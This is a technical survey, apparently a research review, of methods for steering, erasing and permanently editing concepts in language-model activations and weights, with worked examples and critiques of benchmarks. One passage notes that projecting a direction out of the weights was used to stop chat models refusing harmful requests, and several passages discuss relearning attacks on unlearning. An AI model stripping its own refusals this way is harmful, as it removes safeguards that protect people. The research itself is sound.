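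Another of their results makes that control more important. For weekdays, they also computed the pullback metric exactly, by differentiating through the last layers of Llama. The resulting path differed from the learned one by an average of 0.2 percent of the distance between the endpoints, which they take as evidence that the encoder is accurate. But both searches started from the straight line, so the paths would also agree this closely if neither had moved far from it. The low weekday energy would then be that of an ordinary straight line. The result for ages also fits this explanation, because the learned path visited only 14 percent of the intermediate ages, while the spline visited 95 percent.

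The spline did badly here as well. A weekday was the most likely next word at only 5 percent of the points along it, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues had found smooth changes from day to day. The two studies used different versions of the model and different prompts, and it isn't clear which difference led to the conflicting results. Either way, a spline that works for one template may not work for a slightly wider range of questions.

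### Prompting and input-dependent steering

Steering on weekdays and ages is easy to score because the answer is a single word that names the concept's value. Most uses of steering involve longer text and concepts such as politeness or sycophancy, whose values nobody has arranged on a curve. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and co-authors, tests steering on longer answers. It scores each answer on how well it expresses a given concept, how well it follows the instruction, and how fluent it is. Asking for the concept in the prompt did better than the steering methods it tested.

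Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, accept that a fixed steering vector is too rigid, but they don't fit a curve. They add a small trainable change to the matrices that compute attention in every layer:

W + λABᵀ

Here W is the original matrix, and A and B are matrices with few columns. The change alters the queries and keys, and therefore how much weight the model gives each earlier token. Its effect on an activation depends on the surrounding text, even though A and B stay fixed after training. Jafari and colleagues train one set of changes per model on pairs of preferred and dispreferred answers for many concepts, then test it on new concepts.

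On AxBench, MetaSteer scored higher than prompting in all six models tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the combined score rose from 1.32 to 1.55 out of 2, mostly because the answers expressed the concept more strongly. In Qwen3 4B, it rose only from 1.53 to 1.59. Instruction-following fell in five of the six models, most in Gemma 2 2B, from 1.77 to 1.47. On a separate test of personality traits, MetaSteer scored above the best earlier method in three models and below it in the other three, with all scores close to the maximum.

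MetaSteer is a weaker challenge to prompting than it seems. It makes the same changes to the model for every concept, so the model can learn which concept to express only from its input. This amounts to training the model to respond better to requests for a concept. MetaSteer's training data also came from the same developers as AxBench, which may help it on that benchmark even with concepts it wasn't trained on.

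Jafari and colleagues compared MetaSteer's average shift in activations with an ordinary steering vector for the same concept. Agreement varied by concept. Low agreement shows that MetaSteer moves activations in a different direction from that vector, but not that the concept lies on a curve, since another straight direction might match the shift better.

Wurgaft and colleagues didn't compare manifold steering with prompting. For their language tasks, rewriting the question would change the answer from Monday to Thursday without access to the model's activations. The car is a better case for steering, because the network that predicts its position takes images and actions as input, so nobody can use words to move the predicted position further up the hill.

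## Removing a concept while staying close to natural activations

An edit that removes weekdays altogether has no target activation to move toward, unlike an edit that changes Monday to Thursday. The simplest erasure methods delete a direction from the activations. A newer method, MANCE, is also meant to keep each edited activation close to those the network produces naturally.

### Projecting out a direction

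Deleting the component of an activation h along a direction s of length 1 gives

h − (s·h)s

The difficulty is choosing s, because a linear probe's weights can be the wrong choice despite being a seemingly natural one. In the earlier example x = f·(1, 0) + g·(1, 1), the weights (1, −1) read the concept f and ignore the unrelated g. Deleting that direction leaves only the component along (1, 1), which is proportional to f + 2g, so a new probe can still partly read f.

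INLP (iterative nullspace projection), which Shauli Ravfogel and co-authors proposed in 2020, addresses this by repeating the step. It trains a linear probe, deletes the direction of the probe's weights, trains another probe on what remains, and so on. In the example, the second round deletes (1, 1), which leaves neither f nor g. Deleting (1, 0) instead would have removed f in one round and kept g.

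Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, used INLP to remove part-of-speech information from BERT's 768-dimensional activations. Twenty rounds deleted 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for their own method, and after INLP a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

### LEACE

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) relies on a theorem that every class has the same average activation if and only if no linear probe can predict the class better than a constant guess. A linear probe's average output over a class equals its output at the class's average activation, so if the class averages are equal, the average outputs are too. The losses used to train probes are convex, so replacing varied outputs with their average never increases the loss, and a constant guess does at least as well as the probe. Conversely,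 if the class averages differ, some linear probe can use the difference to do better than a constant guess.

Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance, among all edits that consist of a matrix and a constant shift. For a concept that is either present or absent, its formula simplifies to

x − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

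where δ is the difference between the two class averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the activations. (If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.) Each activation moves along δ by an amount that depends on the covariance.

Suppose activations have two coordinates with mean zero, variances 2 and 1, and covariance 1, and the class averages differ only in the first coordinate. Plain projection along δ turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂), with an average squared change of 2. LEACE turns it into (x₂, x₂), with an average squared change of 1. For example, the activation (3, 1) becomes (0, 1) under projection and (1, 1) under LEACE. LEACE keeps the part of the first coordinate that the second predicts linearly, because that part carries no linear information about the concept.

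The usual way of erasing a concept with a steering vector is the same edit as LEACE if the activations' coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Real activations rarely meet these conditions. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove the equivalence in *MidSteer* for activations with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction.

Belrose and colleagues also put edited activations back into language models. They removed part-of-speech information before every layer, fitting each edit on activations already changed by the earlier edits. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting random subspaces of the same size had no measurable effect. An older method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised the loss to 3.24. Both methods prevent linear classifiers from detecting part of speech, so much of the older method's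 extra loss probably comes from damage to other information.

### What a nonlinear probe can still read

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes and only the data used to fit the edit. On new data, the class averages may differ slightly. A larger limitation is that nonlinear probes may still detect the concept. In the earlier example of four animals, the striped pair at (0, 0) and (4, 4) and the plain pair at (4, 0) and (0, 4) both average to (2, 2), so LEACE changes nothing, but a kernel classifier can still separate the two pairs.

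Two other methods try to remove nonlinear information. IGBP (2023) repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves every activation to the probe's decision boundary. Obliviator (2025) maps activations into a space of nonlinear features and deletes the directions there that best predict the concept. Its output can have a different number of dimensions from its input, in which case it can't be put back into the network.

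Belrose and colleagues doubt that any method can hide a concept from all nonlinear probes without causing other damage, unless it uses detailed knowledge of how the data are generated. In the worst case, an activation could contain the concept in encrypted form.

### How MANCE edits an activation

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, start from what they call the Manifold Constraint Hypothesis. It predicts that, of two edits that remove a concept equally well, the one that stays on the natural-activation manifold will do less damage to other concepts. Their method, manifold aware concept erasure, approximates the manifold around each activation by its tangent space. It runs for 60 rounds:

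1. *Train a probe.* Every eighth round, train a new nonlinear probe for the concept on the activations as edited so far. Earlier edits may have removed only the most obvious traces.
2. *Find the tangent space.* For each activation x, find its nearest neighbours among the original, unedited activations. Subtract the neighbours' average and compute the directions v₁, v₂, … in which they vary most, with singular values σ₁, σ₂, … that measure the spread. TwoNN sets the number of directions to keep, with a minimum of eight.
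3. *Project the gradient.* Compute the direction u, of length 1, in which the probe's output rises fastest. Keep only its part in the tangent space and give more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more: d = σ₁(v₁·u)v₁ + σ₂(v₂·u)v₂ + …. Rescale d to length 1 and call it û.
4. *Take a limited step.* Replace x with x − λ(x·û)û, where λ is the smaller of 64 and 0.1r/|x·û|, and r is the average distance from x to its neighbours.

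The distance moved is λ|x·û|, so it never exceeds a tenth of r.

As an example of a step in three dimensions, let x = (2, 1, 0), with a neighbour on each side at distance 1.41 along the first axis and 0.71 along the second. The example is too small for the minimum of eight directions to apply. The tangent space is the horizontal plane, the singular values are 2 and 1, and r is 1.06. Suppose the probe's gradient is u = (0.4, 0.6, 0.69). Its projection onto the plane is (0.4, 0.6, 0), and multiplying by the singular values gives (0.8, 0.6, 0), which already has length 1.

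The component of x along this direction is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2. The limit is 0.106, so λ = 0.106/2.2 = 0.048, and x moves to (1.915, 0.936, 0). A step of the same length against the full gradient would have moved x to (1.958, 0.936, −0.073), below the plane that contains all the neighbours.

The limit applies to each round separately. r is the distance from the edited activation to its natural neighbours, so if the activation drifts away from them, r grows and the next step may be longer. No part of the procedure moves the activation back towards them. The reported concept scores also don't measure how far the final edited activations are from natural ones.

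### What MANCE+ and MANCE++ add

MANCE+ applies LEACE before the first round. MANCE++ applies LEACE and then removes a difference in spread between activations with the concept and activations without it. It subtracts the second group's covariance matrix from the first's and deletes the two directions in which the matrices differ most.

For the four animals, the covariance matrices are [[4, 4], [4, 4]] for the striped pair and [[4, −4], [−4, 4]] for the plain pair. Their difference is largest along the two diagonals. Deleting both directions erases stripes completely, but it also puts all four animals at the same point. Deleting two directions from a space with hundreds of dimensions loses much less, though the loss can still matter if a control concept uses them.

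### Leakage, damage budgets and coverage

Avitan and colleagues use four measures:

- *Leakage* is the accuracy of a fresh nonlinear probe for the erased concept, minus the accuracy of always guessing the more common class. Accuracies of 74 and 54 percent give a leakage of 20 points.
- *Control loss* is the fall in a probe's accuracy on another concept that the edit should preserve.
- A *damage budget* is the largest control loss allowed, such as 1 or 3 points. For methods that work in rounds, they report the round with the least leakage among those within budget.
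- *Coverage* is the number of settings in which a method has any result within budget. Mean leakage includes only those settings.

Of the 119 settings, 39 concern text. They cover three concepts in each of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, at the middle layer. Each concept is paired with a control: gender in short biographies with profession, the safety of an answer with helpfulness, and sycophancy with a preference between answers.

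The other 80 use activations that CLIP, an OpenAI model that encodes images, produces for celebrity photographs from the CelebA collection. The researchers erased each of 40 facial attributes twice, once with the five attributes least correlated with it as controls and once with the five most correlated.

The table gives the text results. "At chance" means that leakage was within half a point of zero.

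| Method | Leakage, 1-point budget | Within budget | At chance | Leakage, 3-point budget | Within budget | At chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 38 | 5 | 18.6 | 39 | 5 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 38 | 7 | 13.8 | 39 | 7 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 37 | 4 | 9.4 | 38 | 4 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 39 | 13 | 4.0 | 39 | 13 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 35 | 13 | 2.0 | 39 | 20 |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 | 38 | 23 | 1.0 | 39 | 25 |
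| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 33 | 19 | 0.0 | 37 | 32 |

In a separate comparison that averages absolute values, adding MANCE at a 1-point budget cut mean leakage from 19.1 to 1.5 points for LEACE, from 15.2 to 1.8 for INLP, and from 11.5 to 1.6 for IGBP. At that budget, MANCE+ is slightly better than MANCE++, with less leakage and five more settings within budget. The extra step of MANCE++ helps only when the budget allows more damage. MANCE is also slow, taking about eight minutes for one setting on a fast graphics processor, compared with four seconds for LEACE.

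### Reading Obliviator's zero

Mean leakage is averaged only over the attributes on which a method stays within budget, so a method that fails on many attributes can still have a low mean. This matters most for Obliviator. On CelebA with correlated controls and a 1-point budget, Obliviator has a mean leakage of 0.0, but over only 2 of the 40 attributes, while MANCE++ has a mean of 0.5 over 19. At a 3-point budget, Obliviator has a mean of 0.0 over 15 attributes, and MANCE++ has 2.6 over 34.

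The same reasoning weakens the case for MANCE++. With correlated controls and a 1-point budget, it brought 15 of the 40 attributes to chance, while INLP brought 26 to chance and kept all 40 within budget. Many of these successes mean little for any method, because some attributes are rare. For baldness, answering "not bald" every time is almost always right, so a probe has little room to do better, and even LEACE scores zero.

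The paper's results for text are inconsistent. One table gives Obliviator a leakage of 0.0 and lists only 13 of the 39 settings as within budget. The main table and the results for individual settings show it within budget in all 39 and at chance in 13, with a mean leakage of 4.3. The 0.0 therefore seems to be an average over only the 13 settings where Obliviator reached chance.

### Whether the tangent space explains the gain

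To test their hypothesis, Avitan and colleagues compared MANCE++ with AmbCE++, a version that follows the full gradient. At a 1-point budget, AmbCE++ had leakage of 5.7 points and stayed within budget in only 20 of the text settings. At a 3-point budget, its leakage was 9.8 points and it stayed within budget in only 30. They conclude that MANCE++'s gain comes from the manifold constraint.

But AmbCE++ also lacks the limit on each activation's movement. It uses the average λ of MANCE++, 29.31, for every activation, and the researchers describe this as a step of the same effective size. However, λ is not a distance, and under the limit it is largest for activations with almost no component along û. In the worked example, x had a λ of 0.048. Another activation with the same r but a component of only 0.002 would have a λ of 53. If AmbCE++ used their average, about 27, with the same update rule,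 it would move x along the full gradient by 37, or 35 times the distance to its neighbours.

Oversized steps seem to explain the results. AmbCE++ starts from activations that LEACE and the covariance step have already edited, and these starting points were within the 1-point budget in 30 settings. AmbCE++ was within it in only 20, so in at least ten settings every round, including the first, exceeded the budget even though the starting point had not. A fairer comparison would follow the full gradient but keep the limit of 0.1r.

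If the hypothesis is right, MANCE should also help most where the data have few dimensions relative to the activation space. At the layers for which the paper gives estimates, the intrinsic dimension was 34 to 53 for the sycophancy data and 365 to 461 for the gender data. But MANCE had little left to remove for sycophancy, because LEACE with the covariance step left only 0.3 points of leakage on average. The clearest gains were on gender, where the tangent space is much larger and so restricts edits much less. This mismatch is evidence against the hypothesis, but it isn't decisive because the dimension estimates come from different layers than the main results.

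### Whether a probe at chance means the concept is gone

A probe can score at chance because it has failed to learn. In Gemma 3 12B, the gender probe scored 53.9 percent after LEACE, exactly the share of the larger class. It scored 60.6 percent after the covariance step, which only deletes further directions. Deleting directions can't add information about gender, so at least as much was present after LEACE, and the first probe failed to detect it.

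Many of MANCE++'s best results also exactly equal the share of the larger class, which is the score a probe would get by always predicting that class. This could mean nothing was left to learn, or that training stopped too early. The test probe has 128 hidden units, while the probe that guides the edit has 512 and trains for four times as many steps. A stronger test probe might find more information about the concept.

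Avitan and colleagues add to this problem by picking the best of up to 60 rounds using the same test examples on which they report the score. A probe is more likely to fail in at least one of 60 rounds than in the single round LEACE has. They could avoid this by choosing the round on the validation examples, which they used only to decide when to stop training the probes.

The evidence for low damage is also narrow. Each text setting has only one control concept. For safety, the change in accuracy on helpfulness after MANCE++ was exactly 0.0 in 10 of the 13 models, although each test had 2,400 examples. A likely explanation is that the helpfulness probe gave the same answer to every example before and after the edit, in which case it couldn't have detected any damage. On CelebA, control loss is an average over five attributes, so a 3-point budget allows one attribute to lose 15 points if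 the others lose none.

All these scores come from probes. Avitan and colleagues didn't put the edited activations back into the language models, so we don't know whether the edits would make the models write less about gender or become less sycophantic, or whether their text would stay fluent.

### Correlated attributes and the overlap bound

Wang and colleagues' overlap bound implies that no edit can thoroughly remove a concept without disturbing others that share its region. MANCE++ seems to come close on CelebA, bringing 28 of the 40 attributes to chance at a 3-point budget even with the most correlated controls. Its mean leakage is also low, at 2.6 points, but most of that comes from two attributes, "male" and "wearing lipstick", and the mean excludes six others for which no round was within budget.

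Many of the "most correlated" controls are barely correlated with their attributes. For pale skin, the strongest correlation is 0.12. Only 11 attributes have a control with a correlation above 0.5. The table shows leakage for these 11, and LEACE was within the 5-point budget for all of them.

| Attribute removed | Strongest correlation with a control | LEACE | MANCE++, 3-point budget | MANCE++, 5-point budget |
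|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy makeup | 0.82 | 25.0 | over budget | 13.0 |
| Wearing lipstick | 0.82 | 40.0 | 35.0 | 28.7 |
| Male | 0.80 | 37.3 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| High cheekbones | 0.69 | 21.7 | over budget | over budget |
| Smiling | 0.69 | 30.3 | over budget | over budget |
| Goatee | 0.56 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No beard | 0.56 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mouth slightly open | 0.53 | 13.7 | 10.3 | −0.7 |
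| Five o'clock shadow | 0.53 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sideburns | 0.52 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Attractive | 0.51 | 15.3 | over budget | 15.3 |

At 3 points, MANCE++ succeeded on four of the 11. All four had to do with facial hair, and LEACE had left little to remove for them. For "male", MANCE++ did no better than LEACE even at 5 points.

No method could do much better on "male", because the labels for sex and lipstick are strongly correlated. If half of the people in the photographs are men and half wear lipstick, then with a correlation of 0.80 between being a woman and wearing lipstick, a probe that reads lipstick perfectly can guess a person's sex correctly 90 percent of the time. Bringing "male" to chance therefore requires making lipstick almost unreadable. Lipstick is one of the five controls, so a 40-point drop in its accuracy would lower their average by 8 points even if the other four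 did not change.

When the controls were concepts uncorrelated with "male", such as narrow eyes and blurriness, MANCE++ reduced prediction of "male" to chance with at most 1 point of control loss. It presumably also destroyed most of the information about lipstick, which wasn't among the controls. Low control loss therefore doesn't rule out damage to concepts outside the control set.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a related limit for linear probes. Suppose an edit makes the average activations of men and women equal among people who wear lipstick, and also among people who don't. Call these two averages m₁ and m₀. Over everyone, the averages for men and women then differ by

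β(m₁ − m₀)

where β is the share of men who wear lipstick minus the share of women who do. LEACE requires this difference to be zero. Since β isn't zero, m₁ and m₀ would have to be equal, and no linear probe could then read lipstick. So if LEACE has removed "male" and lipstick is still linearly readable, a linear probe can still tell men from women among people who wear lipstick, among those who don't, or in both groups. He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of CelebA attributes in four image models and found leakage of this kind after LEACE in every model.

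A proposed variant of LEACE equalises the averages only within each group of examples that share the same retained label. It leaves whatever that label reveals about the concept, which is sometimes the right goal. For example, a hospital that shares encoded chest X-rays for diagnosing a collapsed lung can't hide what the diagnosis implies about chest tubes, but it can try to hide any further information about them. The leakage measure used for MANCE would count both kinds of information.

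These limits come from correlations between labels, whereas the overlap bound concerns how far activations move. If an edit shifted every activation by ten units in a direction that no control probe uses, the disturbance in Wang and colleagues' bound would be ten units, but the MANCE experiments would measure no damage. Low control loss is therefore compatible with the bound, even setting aside the gaps in its proof.

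Two attributes' regions can share many activations even when their labels are uncorrelated. Smiling and black hair are an example, since a photograph of a smiling person with black hair lies in both regions. With black hair and four other uncorrelated attributes as controls, MANCE++ brought "smiling" to chance within a 1-point budget. With high cheekbones and other correlated attributes as controls, it had no result within even 5 points. For probes on CelebA, correlation with the control attributes therefore predicts damage better than shared activations do.

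## Making the edit permanent in the weights

LEACE and MANCE change activations while a network runs. Whoever runs the network has to apply the edit for every input, and anyone with a copy of the weights can leave it out. A permanent edit changes the weights so that the network computes the edited activations by itself.

For some edits this is easy. Suppose a layer adds Wx to the main activation, and someone wants to delete the component along a direction s of length 1. Because

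(I − ssᵀ)(Wx) = ((I − ssᵀ)W)x

replacing W with (I − ssᵀ)W does the same as editing the layer's output each time. Doing this for every matrix that writes to the main activation removes the direction from the whole model. Andy Arditi and co-authors used this method in 2024 to stop chat models from refusing harmful requests.

No single matrix can reproduce manifold steering or MANCE, because their changes depend nonlinearly on the activation. Deleting a direction everywhere also affects every other concept that uses it. A more selective edit would change only the weights that produce the concept, but those weights have to be found first.

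### Whether localisation guides editing

In 2022, Kevin Meng and co-authors introduced ROME, which replaces a fact in a language model by changing one matrix in one MLP layer. They chose the layer by causal tracing, a form of activation patching:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of". In one example, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for the words "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
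3. Keep the noise, but restore the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers at one token. The share of the lost probability that returns is the tracing effect.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing works better at layers with larger tracing effects. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completes correctly. For each fact, they used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

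At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and score was −0.13. Across all nine layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 percent.

ROME scored above 96 percent on average at every tested layer except the last, so there were few failures for causal tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer. Across these combinations of method and goal, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average. That left much more for causal tracing to explain, but the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2 percentage points.

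Their explanation is that causal tracing shows where activations carry a fact, which is different from showing where to edit it. An edit at an earlier or later layer can override the fact. So even if a concept region passes every patching test, its location may not show which weights to change.

### Overriding a fact or removing it

Hase and colleagues' main score measures whether the model gives the new answer, not whether the old fact is gone. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that location matters more when the goal is to remove a fact. In their account, some MLP layers look up facts about a subject and add them to the activation, and later components extract the answer. Causal tracing tends to pick out the later components. Editing these can leave the fact in the activation, and the model may still use it to answer a different kind of question.

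To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They picked the MLP layers over which the probes' accuracy rose fastest, and fine-tuned only those layers so that the model would give a wrong sport. For comparison, they also fine-tuned components chosen by causal tracing and, separately, the whole model.

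Guo and colleagues report that edits to the lookup layers held up better when they turned the question into multiple choice and when they retrained the model on half of the edited facts and tested it on the other half. Editing components chosen by causal tracing often did no better than editing the whole model, which agrees with the earlier result. The useful place to remove a concept may therefore be where it first enters the activations.

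Neither group could check where their models stored the facts. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on text that included personal details of 1,200 fictional people. They divided the people into six groups and let text about each group update only that group's randomly chosen 5 percent of the eligible weights. Ordinary text could update all the weights.

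Boglioni and colleagues report that current unlearning methods mostly miss the weights that hold the details, even when the model's answers look right, and that attacks can bring the details back. A simple gradient-based method aimed at the known weights removed the details and resisted the attacks. However, Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues found in 2025 that confining unlearning to the region known to hold the information didn't always improve the balance between forgetting and retention. Ordinary training also may not confine a fact to a small set of weights.

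### PISCES

PISCES, the method of Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, looks for a concept inside the weights of the MLP layers. The output of an MLP layer is a sum

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

where the vectors v are rows of a weight matrix and the numbers a depend on the input. Changing a vector is permanent, but it affects the output only when the corresponding a isn't zero. One vector often serves several concepts, so PISCES splits each of them into features:

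1. *Split the vectors.* Take a sparse autoencoder trained on the layer's outputs and apply it to the vectors v. This makes sense because the outputs are sums of these vectors.
2. *Find the concept's features.* Multiply each feature's direction by the matrix that turns activations into scores for the next word. Keep features whose highest or lowest scores go to words for the concept. For Greek culture, the researchers kept a feature for "Greek", "Greece" and "griech", and rejected one that mixed "Greece" with "Italians" and "Egyptians".
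3. *Choose the vectors to edit.* If the feature's largest value in any vector is m, edit only vectors in which its value is at least τm, where τ is between 0 and 1. Rebuilding a vector from its features introduces a small error, so editing all of them would do more damage.
4. *Reverse the feature.* Set its value to −μm, rebuild the vector from its features, and put it back into the model. The sign is the other way round for vectors that the model uses with a negative a.

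Suppose a vector is 3 times a Harry Potter feature plus 2 times a castle feature, with m = 4, τ = 0.5 and μ = 10. The value 3 is above the threshold of 2, so PISCES changes the vector to −40 times the Harry Potter feature plus 2 times the castle feature. Plain removal would have set the Harry Potter coefficient to 0. The researchers tried values of μ from 4 to 50, so the edit always writes a strong signal against the concept. This signal can cancel a concept that other components still supply, as in the tiny network of Makelov and colleagues.

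Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed eleven concepts, such as golf, guns and ancient Rome, from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the models with 50 open questions about each concept, questions about similar topics, and the general-knowledge test MMLU. For the relearning test, they fine-tuned the edited model on text about the concept, after filtering out sentences that might answer the questions. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's.

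| Model | Method | Concept | Similar topics | General knowledge | Concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| | AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
| | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| | AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |
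| | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

MEMIT spreads a ROME-style edit over several layers. RMU fine-tunes the model to disrupt its activations on text about the concept, and ELM trains a small addition to the weights to change the model's output.

In Llama, PISCES and RMU performed almost equally except on the relearning test, where PISCES did much better. In Gemma, MEMIT resisted relearning as well as PISCES, but it destroyed over 40 percent of the model's general knowledge. After relearning, both models edited with PISCES recovered more than half of their original accuracy, although the text they relearned from was meant to contain no answers. Much of the knowledge had probably survived the edit.

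The results behind the averages differ widely between concepts. In Gemma, accuracy on golf fell to 4 percent but returned to 77 percent after relearning, while accuracy on gambling fell to 10 percent and rose back to only 27 percent. Accuracy on uranium fell only to 37 percent, because the features the researchers found represented nuclear matters in general. Removing guns took 17 features and reduced general knowledge by 15 percent and accuracy on similar topics by 35 percent.

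Because PISCES chooses features by their words, it may also remove a concept's vocabulary more than its facts. When the researchers asked the edited Gemma where on a golf course the ball has to be sunk, it described the pocket of a pool table. PISCES leaves the attention heads unchanged, which may also store knowledge. Sparse autoencoders often spread curved concepts over many features, and the tests didn't include a concept with ordered values, such as weekdays.

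### AlphaEdit

AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and co-authors presented at ICLR in 2025, starts with the knowledge an edit should preserve. It treats an MLP matrix W as a memory that maps an input vector k, called a key, to an output Wk. The user collects keys for the knowledge to be preserved and makes them the columns of a matrix K₀. A weight change Δ preserves this knowledge if ΔK₀ = 0.

To meet this condition, AlphaEdit finds the directions in which the preserved keys have no component. These are the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalue zero. With these eigenvectors as the columns of U, the projection is

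P = UUᵀ

Since PK₀ = 0, any change Δ becomes harmless to the preserved keys after multiplication by P:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

For example, let W = (1, 2, 3), so that each three-number key gives one output. The preserved keys are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), with outputs 1 and 3. A new fact has the key (2, 1, 1), whose output is 7 and should become 10. The smallest change to W that achieves this is to add (1, 0.5, 0.5), but this also changes the preserved outputs to 2 and 4.5.

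The preserved keys have no component along the third axis, so P keeps only the third coordinate. The smallest change of this kind is (0, 0, 3), which makes W = (1, 2, 6). The new fact's output is now 2 + 2 + 6 = 10, and the preserved outputs are still 1 and 3.

Protecting the listed keys can increase the edit's effect on other keys. The output for (0, 0, 1) was 3, and the projected edit raises it to 6, while the unprojected edit would have raised it only to 3.5. If the new fact's key were (2, 1, 0), no projected edit could change its output, because that key is a combination of the preserved ones. Real keys also vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so AlphaEdit treats directions with very small eigenvalues as empty. As a result, the preserved outputs stay only approximately the same.

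AlphaEdit did badly in the tests of PISCES, where Llama kept 74 percent of its accuracy on the concepts AlphaEdit was supposed to erase. But AlphaEdit is designed to replace individual facts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that erasing uranium with such a method means listing and editing every fact the model knows about it. The loss of general knowledge is more surprising, given AlphaEdit's projection. One likely reason is that the projection protects only the listed keys, and the many edits needed to erase a whole concept disturb other keys.

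### Sparse Concept Anchoring

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, decide where a concept will go before training begins. They tested this on small autoencoders that turn a colour's red, green and blue values into four or five numbers, rescale these to a vector z of length 1, and rebuild the colour from it. To the usual reconstruction error, they add up to three kinds of penalty:

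- *Separation* spreads the colours out. It is the average of (zᵢ·zⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over pairs of colours, which is large only if two vectors lie almost along the same line.
- *Attraction* is 1 − z·v for examples labelled "red". It pulls them towards a fixed direction v along the first axis.
- *Repulsion* includes z₁² for every colour, labelled or not. It keeps other colours off the first axis. A further term pushes colours away from −v.

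After training, the researchers set the weights into and out of the first number to zero, which removes whatever that number represents. They call this weight ablation. They also tried suppression, which deletes the component along v while the network runs and leaves the weights unchanged.

The table shows how much each edit increased the mean squared error, which was 0.00 before editing. Replacing red with a random colour would give an error of 0.33 on average.

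| Colour | Suppression, no repulsion | Weight ablation, no repulsion | Weight ablation, with repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Without repulsion, weight ablation destroyed cyan as well as red. Cyan is the opposite of red, and the network had placed it at the other end of the same axis. Suppression spared cyan because it acts only on activations that point towards red, but zeroing a weight removes both ends of the axis.

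The results with repulsion come from a single model, the most selective of the best models from 60 training runs. Fraser and Wielopolski measured selectivity by how well a colour's similarity to red predicts its error. The R² was 0.98 for the chosen model and 0.86 ± 0.15 over all 60 runs. They attribute the variation to the rescaling step. Once the first number is gone, little of red's vector remains, and rescaling it to length 1 can make it point towards almost any colour.

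Another experiment confined bright colours to two dimensions, where they formed a colour wheel. Ablating both dimensions raised the errors for the four hues in the table to between 0.16 and 0.33 but left black, grey and white unchanged. This method can remove a whole curved concept, but it can't remove a single hue from the wheel.

In each run, about 83 of the 96,064 training examples, or 0.09 percent, had the label "red", but this figure understates the share of colours that were labelled. The examples were repeated draws from only 512 colours, and by the labelling formula, about 30 of these, or 6 percent, would have received the label at least once. A data set with fewer repeats might need a larger share of labels.

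Fraser and Wielopolski haven't tested the method on a language model, where labels are less clear and it isn't obvious which layers to constrain. They had to vary the penalty strengths during training and found no fixed setting that worked. They also didn't test whether further training brings red back. Even after ablation, it might be possible to identify the inputs that have lost their concept by their unusually short vectors before the rescaling step.

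### What each method needs to know, and when

| Method | What the editor needs | When |
|---|---|---|
| PISCES | Features that represent the concept, in a sparse autoencoder for each MLP layer | After training |
| AlphaEdit | The facts to change, the keys to preserve, and the layers to edit | After training |
| Sparse Concept Anchoring | The concept to isolate, and some labelled examples | Before training |

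The findings of Hase and colleagues matter most for AlphaEdit, because its projection doesn't determine which layers to edit. PISCES searches all the MLP layers, so it doesn't depend on causal tracing, but it can remove only what the autoencoder has captured. Sparse Concept Anchoring needs no search, but developers have to know in advance, perhaps by years, which concepts someone will want to remove, and it can't help a model that has already finished training.

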